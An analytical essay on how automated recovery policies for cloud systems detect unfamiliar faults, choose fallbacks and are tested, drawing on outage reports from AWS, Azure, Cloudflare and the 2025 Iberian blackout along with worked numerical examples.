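Dai and colleagues base their uncertainty score on *ensemble disagreement*, which measures how far the predictions of several models differ. Suppose three models predict the load on the receiving servers after a redirection. Predictions of 84%, 85% and 86% have a variance of less than 1, while predictions of 70%, 90% and 110% have a variance of about 267. The method assumes that predictions differ when the models have little relevant data, but the models may also all make the same wrong prediction, and the method never compares predictions with what actually happens.

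*Distance to past incidents* measures how far the current readings are from those in the records. A common version, the Mahalanobis distance, allows for readings that normally move together. For two readings a and b, each measured in standard deviations from its average, with correlation ρ (rho), the squared distance is

d² = (a² − 2ρab + b²) / (1 − ρ²).

Suppose the load on each server and the total number of requests have a correlation of 0.9. A surge of customers could raise both to 2 standard deviations above average, which gives a squared distance of about 4. If server failures raise the load by the same amount while requests stay at their average, the squared distance is 21, because that combination is much less usual. The method works only if a new fault produces unusual readings and the designer has included the instruments that show them.

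*Prediction error* is the difference between the actual next state and the one a learned dynamics model predicted from the current state and action. If the model predicts that the receiving servers will reach 85% and they reach 98%, something unfamiliar may be happening. Prediction error can reveal a fault even when each reading looks plausible on its own. However, the model must predict familiar situations well, and the error for a repair can't be measured until the repair has begun.

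Designers can use *conformal prediction* to set the alarm threshold for any of these scores. Suppose an engineer has the scores of 99 familiar incidents and sets the threshold at the 95th lowest. The next familiar incident is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking, and only five of those places are above the threshold. The false-alarm rate is therefore at most 5%, whatever the distribution of the scores.

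This guarantee requires exchangeability, which means that every ordering of the past incidents and the next familiar one is equally likely. *Foundational World Models Accurately Detect Bimanual Manipulator Failures* (2026), which uses the method on robots, warns that correlated readings, worn hardware and drifting sensors all break this condition. *Safety Monitoring for Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems in Out-of-Distribution Scenarios* (2025) compares two remedies. Robust conformal prediction keeps a guarantee if the distribution shifts by no more than a set amount, while adaptive conformal prediction allows any shift but gives a weaker guarantee. Sometimes the scores are stable enough without these remedies. In *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* (2026), successful robot runs scored similarly on tasks left out of the calibration data.

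A change in the system can also make a detector useless. *EvEMTBench* (2026) tests models that detect faults in simulated power grids. When moved to a different family of grids, the models labelled nearly everything as a fault, including the normal periods before and after one. A software update could have a similar effect on a recovery policy's detector. Even when the conformal guarantee holds, it limits only false alarms, so a detector that never raised an alarm would satisfy it.

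### Results with reinforcement-learning agents

*OOD-RL-Bench* (Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew, 2026) tested eight detectors on a simulated lunar lander with nine kinds of fault. A larger study, *Action-Conditioned Transition Irreversibility for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Reinforcement Learning* (Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew, 2026), compared 15 detectors on six simulated tasks, mostly robots and games. The table shows some of its results. The ranking score, or AUROC, is the chance that a moment during a fault scores higher than a normal moment, so guessing would give 0.5.

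| Detector | Ranking score | Normal moments flagged when catching 95% of faulty ones | Delay at a 5% alarm threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.827 | 38.5% | 53 steps |
| Ensemble disagreement | 0.864 | 34.5% | 27 steps |
| Prediction error, ensemble of models | 0.917 | 22.0% | 12.5 steps |
| ACTI, the researchers' own method | 0.958 | 12.8% | 11 steps |

ACTI predicts each step both forwards and backwards in time, compares the result with what is normal at that point in a run, and averages over 20 steps. A simpler version that predicted only forwards did about as well overall and raised alarms slightly sooner, so Mittag and colleagues recommended it. Most of the benefit seems to come from the comparison with normal behaviour and the averaging.

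These rates are less impressive than they may appear, because a threshold that flags 5% of normal moments would, with one reading a minute, raise 72 false alarms on a day without faults. Designers can reduce false alarms by setting a conformal threshold on the highest score in a whole run, but a higher threshold usually delays detection. In the lunar lander study, the method with the best ranking score took an average of 272 of the 334 available steps to raise an alarm, because its threshold was the highest score it had given to normal validation data. The same type of detector took 12.5 steps in the larger study, which used a lower threshold and different faults.

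The table also covers only four kinds of fault: noisy sensors, missing readings, a sudden shift in the readings, and a stuck actuator. The researchers chose these faults, without looking at the detectors' results, because these were the only ones whose severity they could control properly in every task. Some of the excluded faults were much harder to detect.

Older results may also be too optimistic because detector scores often rise during a run even when nothing is wrong. A test that compares late moments with early ones can make this drift look like a fault. When the researchers pretended that a fault had begun partway through entirely normal runs, eight of the 15 detectors appeared to detect it. For their main results, they avoided this error by comparing each faulty moment with the same moment in a matching normal run.

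### Telling a new fault from a known one

The detectors above learn what normal operation looks like. A recovery policy acts after the system has failed, so these detectors would flag nearly every incident as abnormal. The policy needs a way to detect whether the current failure differs from earlier ones.

Ordinary diagnosis can't tell whether a fault is new. *Failure Diagnosis in Microservice Systems* (2024), a survey, describes the task as picking the type of failure from a predefined set, so a classifier must label a new fault as one of the known types. Open-set diagnosis adds the option "none of these". *Physics-Informed Graph Learning with Uncertainty Awareness for Open-Set Domain Generalization* (2026), a study of machine bearings, classifies a fault as unknown if the nearest known type is too far away, or if it isn't much nearer than the second-nearest type.

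*Open-Set Fault Diagnosis in Multimode Processes via Fine-Grained Deep Feature Representation* (2025) measures how well models recognize new faults in a simulated chemical plant. The models were trained on 13 conditions, including normal operation, and each test added one unknown type of fault. Six existing methods rejected only 1% to 2% of samples from known conditions, but on average each misclassified more than half of the samples of unknown faults as known.

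The existing methods' accuracy depended heavily on which fault was new. When the unknown fault was the loss of one of the plant's feeds, every method classified at least 91% of all test samples correctly. On another unknown fault, their accuracy ranged from about 54% to 93%. Testing only the loss of feed would therefore have made a designer far too confident in some of the methods.

The paper's own method divides each known condition into smaller groups and measures a sample's distance to the nearest one. This helps because the same fault can look different at each production rate, and putting all its examples into one group creates a broad region that a new fault can easily fall into. The method accepted only 1.28% of unknown samples and rejected 1.12% of known ones. This is good evidence that careful design can help greatly, but the training data covered the same production settings as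 the tests. A cloud service after an update is more like a plant running at a setting the model has never seen.

### What these rates mean for a thousand incidents

Suppose 40 of 1,000 incidents are new. A detector that catches 90% of new faults and falsely flags 5% of the rest finds 36, misses 4 and raises 48 false alarms. Fewer than half of its 84 alarms are correct, even though both rates seem good. The following table applies the published rates to the same 1,000 incidents, but only as an illustration, because those rates describe single moments or samples in simulations.

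| Detector | New faults found | Missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example: catches 90%, flags 5% of the rest | 36 | 4 | 48 |
| ACTI, set to catch 95% | 38 | 2 | 123 |
| Existing open-set methods, chemical plant | Fewer than 20 | More than 20 | 11 to 17 |
| New open-set method, chemical plant | 39 or 40 | 0 or 1 | 11 |

Whether 48 false alarms are acceptable depends on how much harm they do. If each one delays a routine repair by 10 minutes, the total delay is 8 hours, which is worth accepting to avoid even one day-long outage. If 25% of faults were new, as in the Transport data, the same detector would find 225 new faults, miss 25 and raise about 38 false alarms. Its alarms would be right 86% of the time, but people would have to handle more than a quarter of all incidents.

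The missed faults are the greater concern. In the first example, the policy handles 916 incidents without an alarm, and only 4 of them (0.4%) are new. Even this low rate may be unacceptable, because the misses are not a random sample of new faults. A detector misses the new faults that most resemble familiar ones, and the policy is also most likely to confidently choose a familiar repair for these faults.

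### When a new fault looks like an old one

Ensemble disagreement, distance to past incidents and prediction error might all have given no early warning on 12 November. The first signs resembled those of earlier gateway failures, so the distance could have been small, and there would have been no prediction error until the newly loaded servers began to fail.

Different faults often produce similar symptoms. Zhuangbin Chen and colleagues (2020) found that engineers at Microsoft reassigned incidents several times for this reason. *TVDiag* (2024) notes that an unavailable service, a server error and corrupted network packets can all cause the same failed calls. Language models don't remove this difficulty. *CloudIR-Bench* (2026) describes a model that blamed failed file uploads on a vague problem with a "backend service, API, or database", when the real cause was a configuration change in a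 load balancer. The answer still received high automatic scores because it shared many words with the correct one.

The lunar lander experiment shows how badly detectors can do in this situation. One fault delayed the lander's readings by up to ten steps. Each delayed reading was normal on its own, so methods that looked at readings separately could not detect the fault. The best detector had a ranking score of 0.697, and catching 95% of the faulty moments meant flagging about 85% of the normal ones.

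If two faults produce exactly the same readings, no detector can separate them, and only their frequencies are left to go on. Suppose that 99 of 100 incidents with these readings are familiar and one is new. A policy that is 99% confident is then perfectly calibrated, but it may still be wrong to act. If redirecting gains 1 unit of reward in a familiar incident and loses 1,000 in a new one, the expected result is

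0.99 × 1 − 0.01 × 1,000 ≈ −9.

Better detection or calibration can't solve this. The policy needs either a more cautious way of weighing the possible loss or some new evidence.

### Probing, waiting and what delay costs

The software can gather some evidence without risk by reading another measurement. In one type of Transport incident, an alert showed that mail servers couldn't connect to a gateway, but the error logs didn't show why. A count of network sockets revealed that a single process held 14,923 of the 15,276 in use. *Robust Failure Diagnosis of Microservice System through Multimodal Data* (2023) similarly finds that no single type of data could distinguish five kinds of injected failure. *Diviner* requires its diagnostic agent to keep several explanations open, choose checks that would distinguish between them, and change its plan when the results contradict it. In November, a count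 of the gateways still responding might have distinguished a loss of servers from a surge in traffic in much less than three hours.

If no measurement can distinguish between the explanations, the policy can probe the system with a small action, but that action must be able to trigger the suspected fault. In the example of a hundred servers with a hidden fault that locks them up at 95% load, spreading a little extra traffic over all of them might raise the load from 80% to 81% and reveal nothing. Sending enough traffic to push one server to 97% would test the limit while putting only that server at risk, provided that its users don't overload the others if it locks up.

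Suppose the test server locks up 95% of the time if the new fault is present and 1% of the time otherwise. If it survives, the chance of the new fault falls from 1% to

(0.01 × 0.05) / (0.01 × 0.05 + 0.99 × 0.99) ≈ 0.05%.

Redirecting now has an expected gain of about 0.5 instead of an expected loss of 9, so one probe has reversed the decision. If the server locks up instead, the chance of the new fault rises to about 49%, and redirecting everyone would be reckless. These figures assume that the designer has thought of a hidden load limit and knows how to test for it. A probe that tests the wrong explanation could give false reassurance.

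Waiting can help even without a specific theory. When Mittag and colleagues averaged ACTI's scores over 20 steps instead of using only the latest, the ranking score for faults of moderate severity rose from 0.929 to 0.969. The average delay also rose, from 2.2 to 6.2 steps, which would be four more minutes at one reading a minute.

How much those minutes matter depends on how fast the failure spreads. Suppose it starts in 1% of servers and doubles every 15 minutes. It would reach 80% in about 95 minutes, similar to the pace in November. Waiting four more minutes would let it grow by a fifth, and waiting half an hour would let it grow fourfold. After half an hour, the spare capacity that made some repairs possible may be gone.

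Slow faults allow much longer waits. In *Integrated Novelty Detection Systems* (2026), one method for finding faulty stations in a Kenyan sensor network raised no false alarms but took about 53 days to detect a fault. That may be acceptable for a slowly failing sensor. But the Spanish and Portuguese grid collapsed in half a minute, so a policy that waited a minute for one more reading would have been too late.

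## Is there always a safe action to fall back on?

If a policy can't identify a fault in time, or a guard blocks its repair, the system still has to do something. The usual fallbacks are to wait, undo the latest change, move the work to a standby, run a fixed procedure, or call a person. Each has ended many failures, but each has also failed or made an outage worse. A fallback's safety depends on the system's condition at that moment, so a designer can't choose one in advance that will be safe in every failure.

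Most of the evidence comes from companies' reports on their own outages. These reports can't show how often fallbacks fail, but some explain the failures in detail.

### When waiting makes the repair bigger

Waiting is reasonable if the damage isn't growing. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* (2025) describes an outage in northern Virginia on 19 and 20 October 2025 in which the damage did grow. At 11:48 p.m. Pacific time, a fault in address records cut off DynamoDB, a database that many other AWS services depend on. Virtual machines that were already running kept running. But the software that manages the physical servers must keep renewing a lease on each one, and the renewals depended on DynamoDB. Leases expired gradually for more than two and a half hours, and AWS couldn't start new virtual machines on servers whose leases had expired.

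Engineers restored the address records by 2:25 a.m. The management software then tried to renew so many leases that its attempts timed out, and it queued more work to try again. Suppose the software can complete 100 renewals a minute, works on all of them at once, and abandons any attempt after ten minutes. It could renew 800 expired leases in eight minutes, but 5,000 would need 50 minutes, so every attempt would time out. In this example, a longer wait lets more leases expire and turns a failure that would have cleared by itself into a metastable one.

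AWS had no established procedure for this situation. After trying several other measures, engineers limited incoming work at 4:14 a.m. and restarted some of the management machines, which emptied their queues. The software had renewed all the leases by 5:28.

Waiting works better if the system has something safe to do when the wait ends. On 30 September 2026, some of Azure's network gateways restarted during an update and couldn't fetch their settings from an overloaded central service. Microsoft's *Azure status history* (2026) reports that, after about 30 minutes of failed attempts, they loaded the last known good settings from their own storage and reconnected. This fallback didn't depend on the service that had failed. A shorter wait would have reconnected customers sooner, but gateways would also have loaded outdated settings after some brief interruptions.

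### What an undo leaves behind

Undoing a change restores the old settings but doesn't reverse everything that happened in the meantime. AWS corrected DynamoDB's address records in 2 hours and 37 minutes, but its virtual-machine service needed another 11 hours and 25 minutes to recover fully. Part of the delay came from a backlog of network settings. AWS could start new machines again by 5:28 a.m., but many had no working network connection until the software processed the backlog.

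Undoing a change also doesn't refill the caches that the change emptied. A cache keeps recent answers in fast storage so that a service doesn't have to look them up again. If it normally answers 95% of requests, only 5% reach the service behind it. When the cache is empty, every request reaches that service, which is 20 times the usual number. On 29 September 2026, a planned software deployment in Azure's Swedish region cleared some caches at the busiest time of day. Two other defects made most lookups bypass the caches, and traffic to the service behind them rose to about 20 times its normal level, according to Microsoft. Reinstalling the old software wouldn't have refilled the caches, because only new lookups can do that.

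Deleted information is harder still to restore. Some Cloudflare customers bring their own blocks of internet addresses, called prefixes, and Cloudflare announces to other networks that it carries traffic for them. On 20 February 2026, a faulty clean-up job withdrew about 1,100 of these prefixes, a quarter of the total. As Tuber and Trumic (2026), in *Cloudflare outage on February 20, 2026*, explained, an engineer stopped the job after 50 minutes, but the last customers waited more than four hours longer because the job had left prefixes in different conditions:

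| What the job had removed | How service returned |
|---|---|
| The announcement | Customers switched it back on themselves |
| The announcement and some links to Cloudflare products | Customers could restore some prefixes but not others |
| The announcement and all links to products | Cloudflare sent a new configuration to every machine at the edge of its network |

Cloudflare restored about 800 prefixes at around 20:20 UTC and the other 300 or so at 23:03. The rollback was difficult partly because customers' chosen settings and the network's live state shared one database. Cloudflare plans to keep separate snapshots of the live state so it can return to a working version almost immediately.

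Older changes can also be harder to reverse. In November 2026, Microsoft's usual methods couldn't quickly reverse the July defect because it was several months old, Rediff reported. Engineers had to write an update that returned the code to its earlier state.

Sometimes an action disables the system meant to undo it. On 23 July 2026, maintenance software cut a datacentre in Azure's West US region off from the wider network. Microsoft's automatic rollback system detected the failure and retried several times, but it needed the connection that had been cut. This account comes from Microsoft's final review, as quoted in Surfing Complexity's *Quick thoughts on Azure Regional Outage from July 23, ’26* (2026). Engineers began their own rollback three hours after the outage started and finished it in 41 minutes, according to the timeline in *The July 23 2026 Azure West US Outage* (Barua, 2026),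 which was taken from Microsoft's preliminary review.

### Predicting whether an action can be undone

A policy could avoid some of these problems if it could estimate reversibility before acting. One way to define it is

R(s, a) = P(the system is close to state s again within time T),

where the policy takes action a in state s and then runs the best available undo. The designer has to choose what counts as "close" and how long T should be. For the Cloudflare job, a limit of three hours would make R about 73%, because 800 of the 1,100 prefixes were back by then. With a limit of six hours it would be 100%, although a customer who had been offline for five hours might disagree.

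Dai and colleagues' policy rejects repairs that are hard to undo. It learned to estimate that difficulty from records of past rollbacks, which works only for actions that someone has already tried to undo. In *Leave No Trace*, Eysenbach, Gu and colleagues (2017) instead had a simulated robot learn to undo its actions while it learned its task. A second policy learned to return the robot to its starting state, and the robot abandoned an attempt when that policy's estimated chance of success fell too low.

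Grinsztajn, Ferret and colleagues (2021), in *There Is No Turning Back*, used only the order of events to estimate whether a change can be reversed. They trained a neural network to predict which of two observations from the same run came first. If a queue fills and empties every day, a full queue is as likely to come before an empty one as after it, so the network can do no better than chance, which suggests the change is reversible. An intact database always comes before the deleted one, so the network can predict the order with near-certainty, and a policy can treat deletion as hard to reverse.

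These estimates describe only the conditions in the training data. Queues fill and empty in ordinary operation, so the order-based method would rate a full queue as reversible, but in a metastable failure the queue stays full. A model trained on routine isolations of single network devices would probably have rated Microsoft's July maintenance as easy to reverse. Designers can guard against the second mistake without any learning by listing what each undo depends on and blocking actions that could disable it.

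### When failover moves the trouble or removes healthy servers

Failover works well if the fault stays where it is and the destination has spare capacity. During the July outage, rerouting traffic gave Microsoft 365 users in North America some relief, according to company updates relayed in the University of Toronto's *Microsoft 365 Service Degradation (North America)* (2026). But the overload can also follow the traffic. In the gateway incident of 30 September, Microsoft found that shifting traffic helped only briefly before the load rose again, and engineers stopped doing it.

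In the AWS outage, failover took working servers out of service. AWS's network load balancers spread requests over many machines, while a separate system checks the health of each machine and removes those that fail. Early on 20 October, this system began using newly started virtual machines whose network settings hadn't arrived yet. Some checks therefore failed even though the load balancers and the machines behind them were healthy. AWS described what followed:

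1. Checks alternated between failure and success, so machines kept leaving and rejoining the service.
2. These changes added load to the health-check system, which slowed down.
3. The delayed checks triggered automatic failover between zones, which took more capacity out of service.
4. Applications saw connection errors if their remaining capacity was too small for their traffic.

Monitoring detected the problem at 6:52 a.m. Engineers turned off the automatic failover at 9:36, and the connection errors stopped once the healthy machines were back in service. They turned the failover back on at 2:09 p.m., after the virtual-machine service had recovered. While it was off, doing nothing about a failed health check was safer than the standard repair.

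Real failures can also overload the remaining servers. In October 2025, a faulty configuration stopped many nodes of Azure Front Door, Microsoft's content delivery network, from loading properly. As these nodes dropped out, traffic became unbalanced across the others, and even regions without the original fault slowed down, according to ITPro's *The Microsoft Azure outage explained*. Microsoft then brought nodes back in stages so that returning traffic wouldn't overload them.

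A standby must also switch on when needed. In October 2026, a cable fault cut the main power supply to one of Google's three London zones. The resulting disruption lasted about six hours. Google blamed it on the power failure and a misconfigured controller that didn't check both for low voltage and for the physical position of a circuit breaker (Haranas, 2026, *The 10 Biggest Cloud Outages Of 2026*).

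### When the fixed procedure suits a different fault

A common written rule is to restart any copy of a service that fails its health check. In the Swedish incident, each copy had to connect to a database to pass. The surge in traffic used up the network connections, so copies failed the check and restarted automatically, though the database was healthy. Each restart left fewer copies to handle the requests, and retries added to the load. Engineers added copies, computing power and memory without success. At 15:40 UTC they removed the database connection from the health check, and service recovered 18 minutes later. By then, more than five and a half hours had passed since customers first noticed problems.

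The power cut in Spain and Portugal on 28 April 2025 involved a different kind of mismatch. In a final report published by ENTSO-E (2026), the association of European grid operators, a 49-member expert panel found many interacting causes, including oscillations, weak voltage control, and power stations that disconnected or rapidly cut their output.

Grid operators have to control both frequency and voltage. Frequency falls when power stations supply less power than customers use. Voltage depends more on reactive power, which flows back and forth between the grid and its equipment without doing useful work. Supplying reactive power raises the voltage, and absorbing it lowers the voltage.

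Power stations disconnect automatically when the voltage is too high, which is a sensible way to protect their own equipment. But if a station was absorbing reactive power, disconnecting it raises the voltage for the others. Suppose the voltage is 434 kilovolts and each of five stations is lowering it by 1 kilovolt. Four of them are set to disconnect at 435, 436, 437 and 438 kilovolts. If the fifth disconnects for an unrelated reason, the voltage rises to 435 and the first of the four disconnects. That raises the voltage to 436, which disconnects the next station, and so on until all five are disconnected and the voltage is 439.

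ENTSO-E's briefing on the report describes the Iberian collapse as a cascade of such overvoltage disconnections. Frequency began to fall at 12:33:19 local time as the grid lost generation, and two seconds later the last alternating-current lines to France and Morocco disconnected. Automatic load shedding couldn't stop the blackout "due to its overvoltage nature". The cascade took about 90 seconds from the first disconnections, according to Digital Substation.

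Load shedding is the right response to a power shortage, and it looked like the most dependable repair in the earlier cloud examples. When voltage is high, however, it can make the problem worse, because lines that carry less power tend to absorb less reactive power, which raises the voltage. Shedding may therefore have worsened the Iberian overvoltage, but ENTSO-E found only that it failed to stop the cascade. A recovery policy that had learned to shed load whenever frequency fell would have had the same problem, unless its training had also included high voltage.

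### What a person needs in order to help

An engineer who takes over from the software may have no better information than the software had. In the July outage, links between devices still appeared healthy, and the symptoms suggested a routing problem with outside networks. Surfing Complexity quotes Microsoft's explanation that engineers couldn't connect the outage with the repair because the repair's preparatory steps hadn't succeeded. Hochstein's best guess is that the repair was therefore missing from the record of recent changes. Engineers started reviewing changes within about a minute but took between one and three hours to link the failure to the maintenance.

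People also need working tools. In the AWS outage, engineers identified the faulty address records within 50 minutes, but then had to repair internal tools before they could continue the recovery. Customers couldn't open support requests for almost three hours.

Still, in most of these cases people provided the fallback that worked, often by switching off an automatic repair. At AWS they disabled the zone failover, in Sweden they changed the health check, and at Cloudflare they stopped the clean-up job. A recovery policy therefore needs an off switch that engineers can reach when the policy's own system is down.

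### Guards that receive false information

A guard can apply its rule correctly and still allow a harmful action if its information is wrong. Cloudflare's clean-up job was supposed to delete only prefixes that customers had asked to remove. Its database query included a "pending delete" filter but left the filter's value empty. The database server applied the filter only when it had a value, so it returned every prefix, and the job treated them all as waiting for deletion. A guard that checked only whether each prefix was on the deletion list would have approved every deletion.

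Cloudflare had tested the process that customers would follow, but not the case in which the job changed customers' data by itself. The job was meant to make such changes safer by replacing a manual step that Cloudflare considered risky.

Microsoft's July maintenance began as a repair to one optical device, but a defect in the software that calculates a repair's blast radius expanded the request to every optical device connecting the datacentre to the outside. A safety check was meant to confirm that one of the two redundant paths would remain, but it examined each device separately. At a site with only two links, such a check would approve disconnecting the first because the second is still working, and disconnecting the second because the first is still working. Carrying out both requests would cut off the site. Microsoft said its designers had never expected a single request to cover a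 whole datacentre.

The preliminary review gave a slightly different order of events. According to Network World's *Microsoft's Californian outage*, the software checked the redundant path before the work and then added the extra devices. The two versions would call for different repairs. If the list changes after the check, the software should repeat the check on the final list. If the software checks devices one at a time, repeating the check wouldn't help, and it must test their combined effect.

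An earlier incident at Microsoft also began with a wrong list of targets. On 2 February 2026, a regular job that turns off anonymous access to storage accounts changed some of Microsoft's own accounts, which needed that access to work. The company traced this to a data synchronisation problem in the logic that selected the accounts.

False information can also prevent a fallback from starting. During the October outage, AWS's support website moved to another region. Its designers had set it to bypass the account-information system if that system didn't respond. The system did respond, but with invalid data, so the website blocked legitimate users. A shield that relied on such data would have the same weakness.

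### How sound controllers destabilise one another

Two automatic controllers can each work well alone and fail together, especially if they act on old measurements. Suppose two regions share traffic and one has 10 more units of load than the other. Every minute, a controller moves enough traffic to reduce the difference by 60% of what it was a minute earlier. If D is the difference and K is the total strength of the response, then

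D(t + 1) = D(t) − K × D(t − 1).

One controller gives K = 0.6. A second controller that follows the same rule without coordinating raises it to 1.2:

| Minute | Difference with one controller | Difference with two controllers |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 |
| 1 | 4 | −2 |
| 2 | −2 | −14 |
| 3 | −4.4 | −11.6 |
| 4 | −3.2 | 5.2 |
| 5 | −0.6 | 19.1 |
| 6 | 1.4 | 12.9 |
| 7 | 1.7 | −10.1 |
| 8 | 0.9 | −25.5 |

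(A negative number means the other region now has more load.) The regions settle down with one controller, but with two the swings grow until one region overloads, even though customer traffic stays constant. If measurements were up to date, two controllers would be harmless, and the difference would go from 10 to −2 and then to 0.4.

With a delay of τ (tau) minutes, the regions settle only if

K < 2 sin(π / (4τ + 2)).

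The limit is 1 for a delay of one minute, 0.62 for two and 0.28 for five. The single controller with K = 0.6 is therefore safe in normal conditions but becomes unstable if measurements arrive five minutes late. Monitoring often slows during an outage, as AWS's health checks did. A policy trained as the only controller, with measurements that arrive promptly, could easily learn a response that is too strong for the live system.

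A delay also started the AWS outage. One program regularly writes a plan that lists which load balancers should receive DynamoDB's traffic. Three other programs, in separate zones, independently apply these plans to DynamoDB's address records, so the failure of one doesn't stop the updates. On 19 October, one of the three was unusually slow. It checked that its plan was newer than the one in use, but before it wrote the addresses, a faster program applied a much newer plan. The slow program then replaced that plan with its old one. The faster program's normal clean-up, which removes very old plans, deleted the plan the slow program had just applied. This removed every address for DynamoDB in the region and prevented further automatic updates. Applying new plans, retrying after delays and deleting old plans are all sensible rules, but together they left the records in a state that engineers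 had to repair by hand.

Controllers can also interfere through a shared resource. Later that morning, failed health checks caused automation to shut down machines used by Lambda, an AWS service that runs customers' programs. Since AWS still couldn't reliably start replacements, Lambda ran short of capacity. Redshift, AWS's data-analysis service, tried to replace machines whose credentials had expired, but the replacements couldn't start. This left the affected databases stuck partway through the change and unable to answer queries. Shutting down a suspect machine is much less safe when nothing can replace it.

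### Limits that work without a diagnosis

Engineers can limit the damage from a bad fallback without knowing the cause of the failure. AWS decided to cap how much capacity a single load balancer can remove during zone failover. Suppose three zones can each carry 100 units, and health checks report that two have failed. The cap allows only one to be removed:

| Situation | Without the cap | With the cap |
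|---|---|---|
| 200 units of traffic, both alarms false | The remaining zone gets 200 units and collapses | Two zones get 100 units each and serve everyone |
| 200 units of traffic, both zones down | The remaining zone gets 200 units and collapses | The working zone gets 100 units, and half of all requests fail |
| 80 units of traffic, both zones down | The remaining zone serves everyone | The working zone gets 40 units, and half of all requests fail |

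The cap does better in the first two cases and worse in the last. It is a good choice if false alarms are common or spare capacity is small. But if each load balancer has its own cap, a thousand of them together can still remove too much shared capacity.

Cloudflare plans a similar limit on changes, which will stop a deployment if withdrawals are unusually fast or widespread. Its faulty job withdrew an average of 22 prefixes a minute, so a limit of 50 would have stopped it in less than three minutes. Such a limit depends on large legitimate changes being rare enough for a person to approve, and on stopping halfway being safe. Stopping halfway would have been safe for Cloudflare's deletions, but a half-finished move between two databases might be worse than a completed one.

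A rate limit on incoming work protects against queues like the one that trapped AWS's management software. AWS said it would make one of its systems accept less work as the queue grows. Such a limit works only if the rejected work can wait and the software can tell which requests matter most. Microsoft had similar limits on 30 September, but they didn't protect critical processing well enough. Limiting the rate of repairs also slows useful ones, which may do more harm than good when a grid has only seconds to recover.

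A single coordinator prevents two controllers from both responding to the same difference in load. In the example, it keeps the total response at 0.6. But the coordinator needs recent measurements and must keep working during the failure, and its mistakes affect everything it controls. AWS used a single plan for DynamoDB's addresses in the region because this made capacity easier to manage. When the clean-up deleted that plan, all the addresses disappeared at once. AWS then turned off the software that made and applied these plans worldwide until it could fix the timing defect and add protection against incorrect plans.

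Isolated zones contain a mistake even if every controller in one zone behaves badly, as long as the zones share nothing important, which is hard to arrange. The three programs that updated DynamoDB's addresses ran in separate zones but wrote to the same records. A defect also made Redshift look up user groups in northern Virginia, so customers in every AWS region who used one common type of login couldn't run queries for about an hour and a half.

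## What tests can show about faults nobody has listed

Caps and isolated zones limit the damage from a bad repair, but an operator still has to decide which repairs a policy may carry out without approval. The usual evidence is a series of tests in which the policy did no harm. The strength of that evidence depends on the number of tests and on how closely the tested faults resemble future ones.

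### What a clean record proves

Suppose a policy does harm in a share p of incidents, and the incidents are independent. The chance of seeing no harm in n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on the harm rate is the value of p that makes this chance 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n.

| Clean trials | Upper bound on the harm rate | Time at five minutes per trial |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 13.9% | 1.7 hours |
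| 100 | 3.0% | 8.3 hours |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 3.5 days |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 104 days |

None of the repairs in Bindschaedler's 100 incidents caused harm, which gives an upper bound of 3% on the rate of harmful repairs. Each of the five fault types had only 20 trials, so the bound for any single type is about 14%. One harmful repair among the 100 would have raised the overall bound to 4.7%.

The trials also have to vary as much as live incidents do. Running one fault thirty thousand times at the same load level would mostly repeat the same measurement.

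Above all, the bound applies only to faults of the kinds in the test, in the same proportions. Suppose 25% of live incidents have a new cause, as in Microsoft's Transport data, and the policy has passed 100 trials on familiar ones. If it might do harm every time it meets a new cause, its overall harm rate could be as high as

0.25 + 0.75 × 0.03 ≈ 27%.

A million more clean trials on familiar faults would lower this figure only to 25%. A Good-Turing estimate can help a team judge how common new faults are, but not how the policy will respond to one.

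### Why testing can't establish very high reliability

Ricky Butler and George Finelli of NASA made the classic argument against relying on tests in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* (1991). Designers of aircraft controls often aim for a failure rate of about one in a billion hours. To support that figure with 95% confidence, engineers would need three billion hours of failure-free operation, which is about 340,000 years on one machine or 340 years on a thousand.

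Butler and Finelli also considered ways around the problem. Reliability growth models extrapolate from the bugs engineers find and fix during development, but they still need an impractical amount of testing for such low failure rates. Separate teams could also write several versions of a program. If two versions each failed once in 10,000 hours and their failures were independent, both would fail in the same hour only once in 100 million hours. But engineers can't assume independence, and measuring how often the versions fail together is as hard as the original problem. In a 1986 experiment by John Knight and Nancy Leveson, 27 separately written versions of a program failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Two recovery policies that learned from the same incident records might also fail on the same faults.

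Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini reached a similar conclusion in 1993. They calculated that, with no other evidence, a system that has run for some period without a failure has only about an even chance of running that long again without one. Microsoft's July defect had caused no visible trouble for more than three months before it led to the November outage.

Testing is more practical for minor harm, where recovery software doesn't need to be as reliable as aircraft controls. An operator who can accept one harmful restart in 10,000 needs about 30,000 clean trials, which is feasible. Severe harm requires far more trials. If a policy makes 1,000 repairs a day and the operator wants at most one regional outage every ten years, the outage rate must be below one in 3.65 million repairs. Showing this would take about 11 million clean trials, or 104 years at five minutes each.

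Another reply is that evidence can come from analysis as well as tests. Littlewood and John Rushby (2012) studied pairs of systems in which one is complex and the other is simple enough that it may have no faults at all. The chance that both fail on the same occasion is at most

P(the complex one fails) × P(the simple one is imperfect).

If a policy does harm in at most 3% of incidents, and engineers are 99% confident that its guard will block every harmful action, the chance of harm in an incident is at most 0.03%. This bound doesn't require the policy and guard to fail independently, because a perfect guard blocks every harmful action whatever the policy does. However, the 99% has to come from proof and review, which cover only what the engineers thought to specify. The safety check in Microsoft's July maintenance failed on a kind of request its designers hadn't expected.

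Fault injection also saves time by letting engineers study how the policy handles a fault without waiting for it to happen. If a serious fault occurs once in 1,000 hours and the policy mishandles it one time in 100, harm occurs on average once in 100,000 hours. The method works only for faults that engineers know how to inject.

### Leaving out whole fault types

Most studies of learned repair divide their incidents into training and test sets at random. *Can LLMs Really Recover Microservice Failures?* (Qi, Luan and colleagues, 2026) introduces R2Act, a benchmark built from 302 incidents covering eight fault types and six services. It tests learning-based methods by five-fold cross-validation, which trains on four-fifths of the incidents, tests on the rest, and repeats until each incident has been in a test set. The average combination of fault and service has about seven incidents, so almost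 every test incident has similar incidents in the training set. A high score therefore shows only that a method can handle the kinds of fault it was trained on. Dai and colleagues' test has the same limitation.

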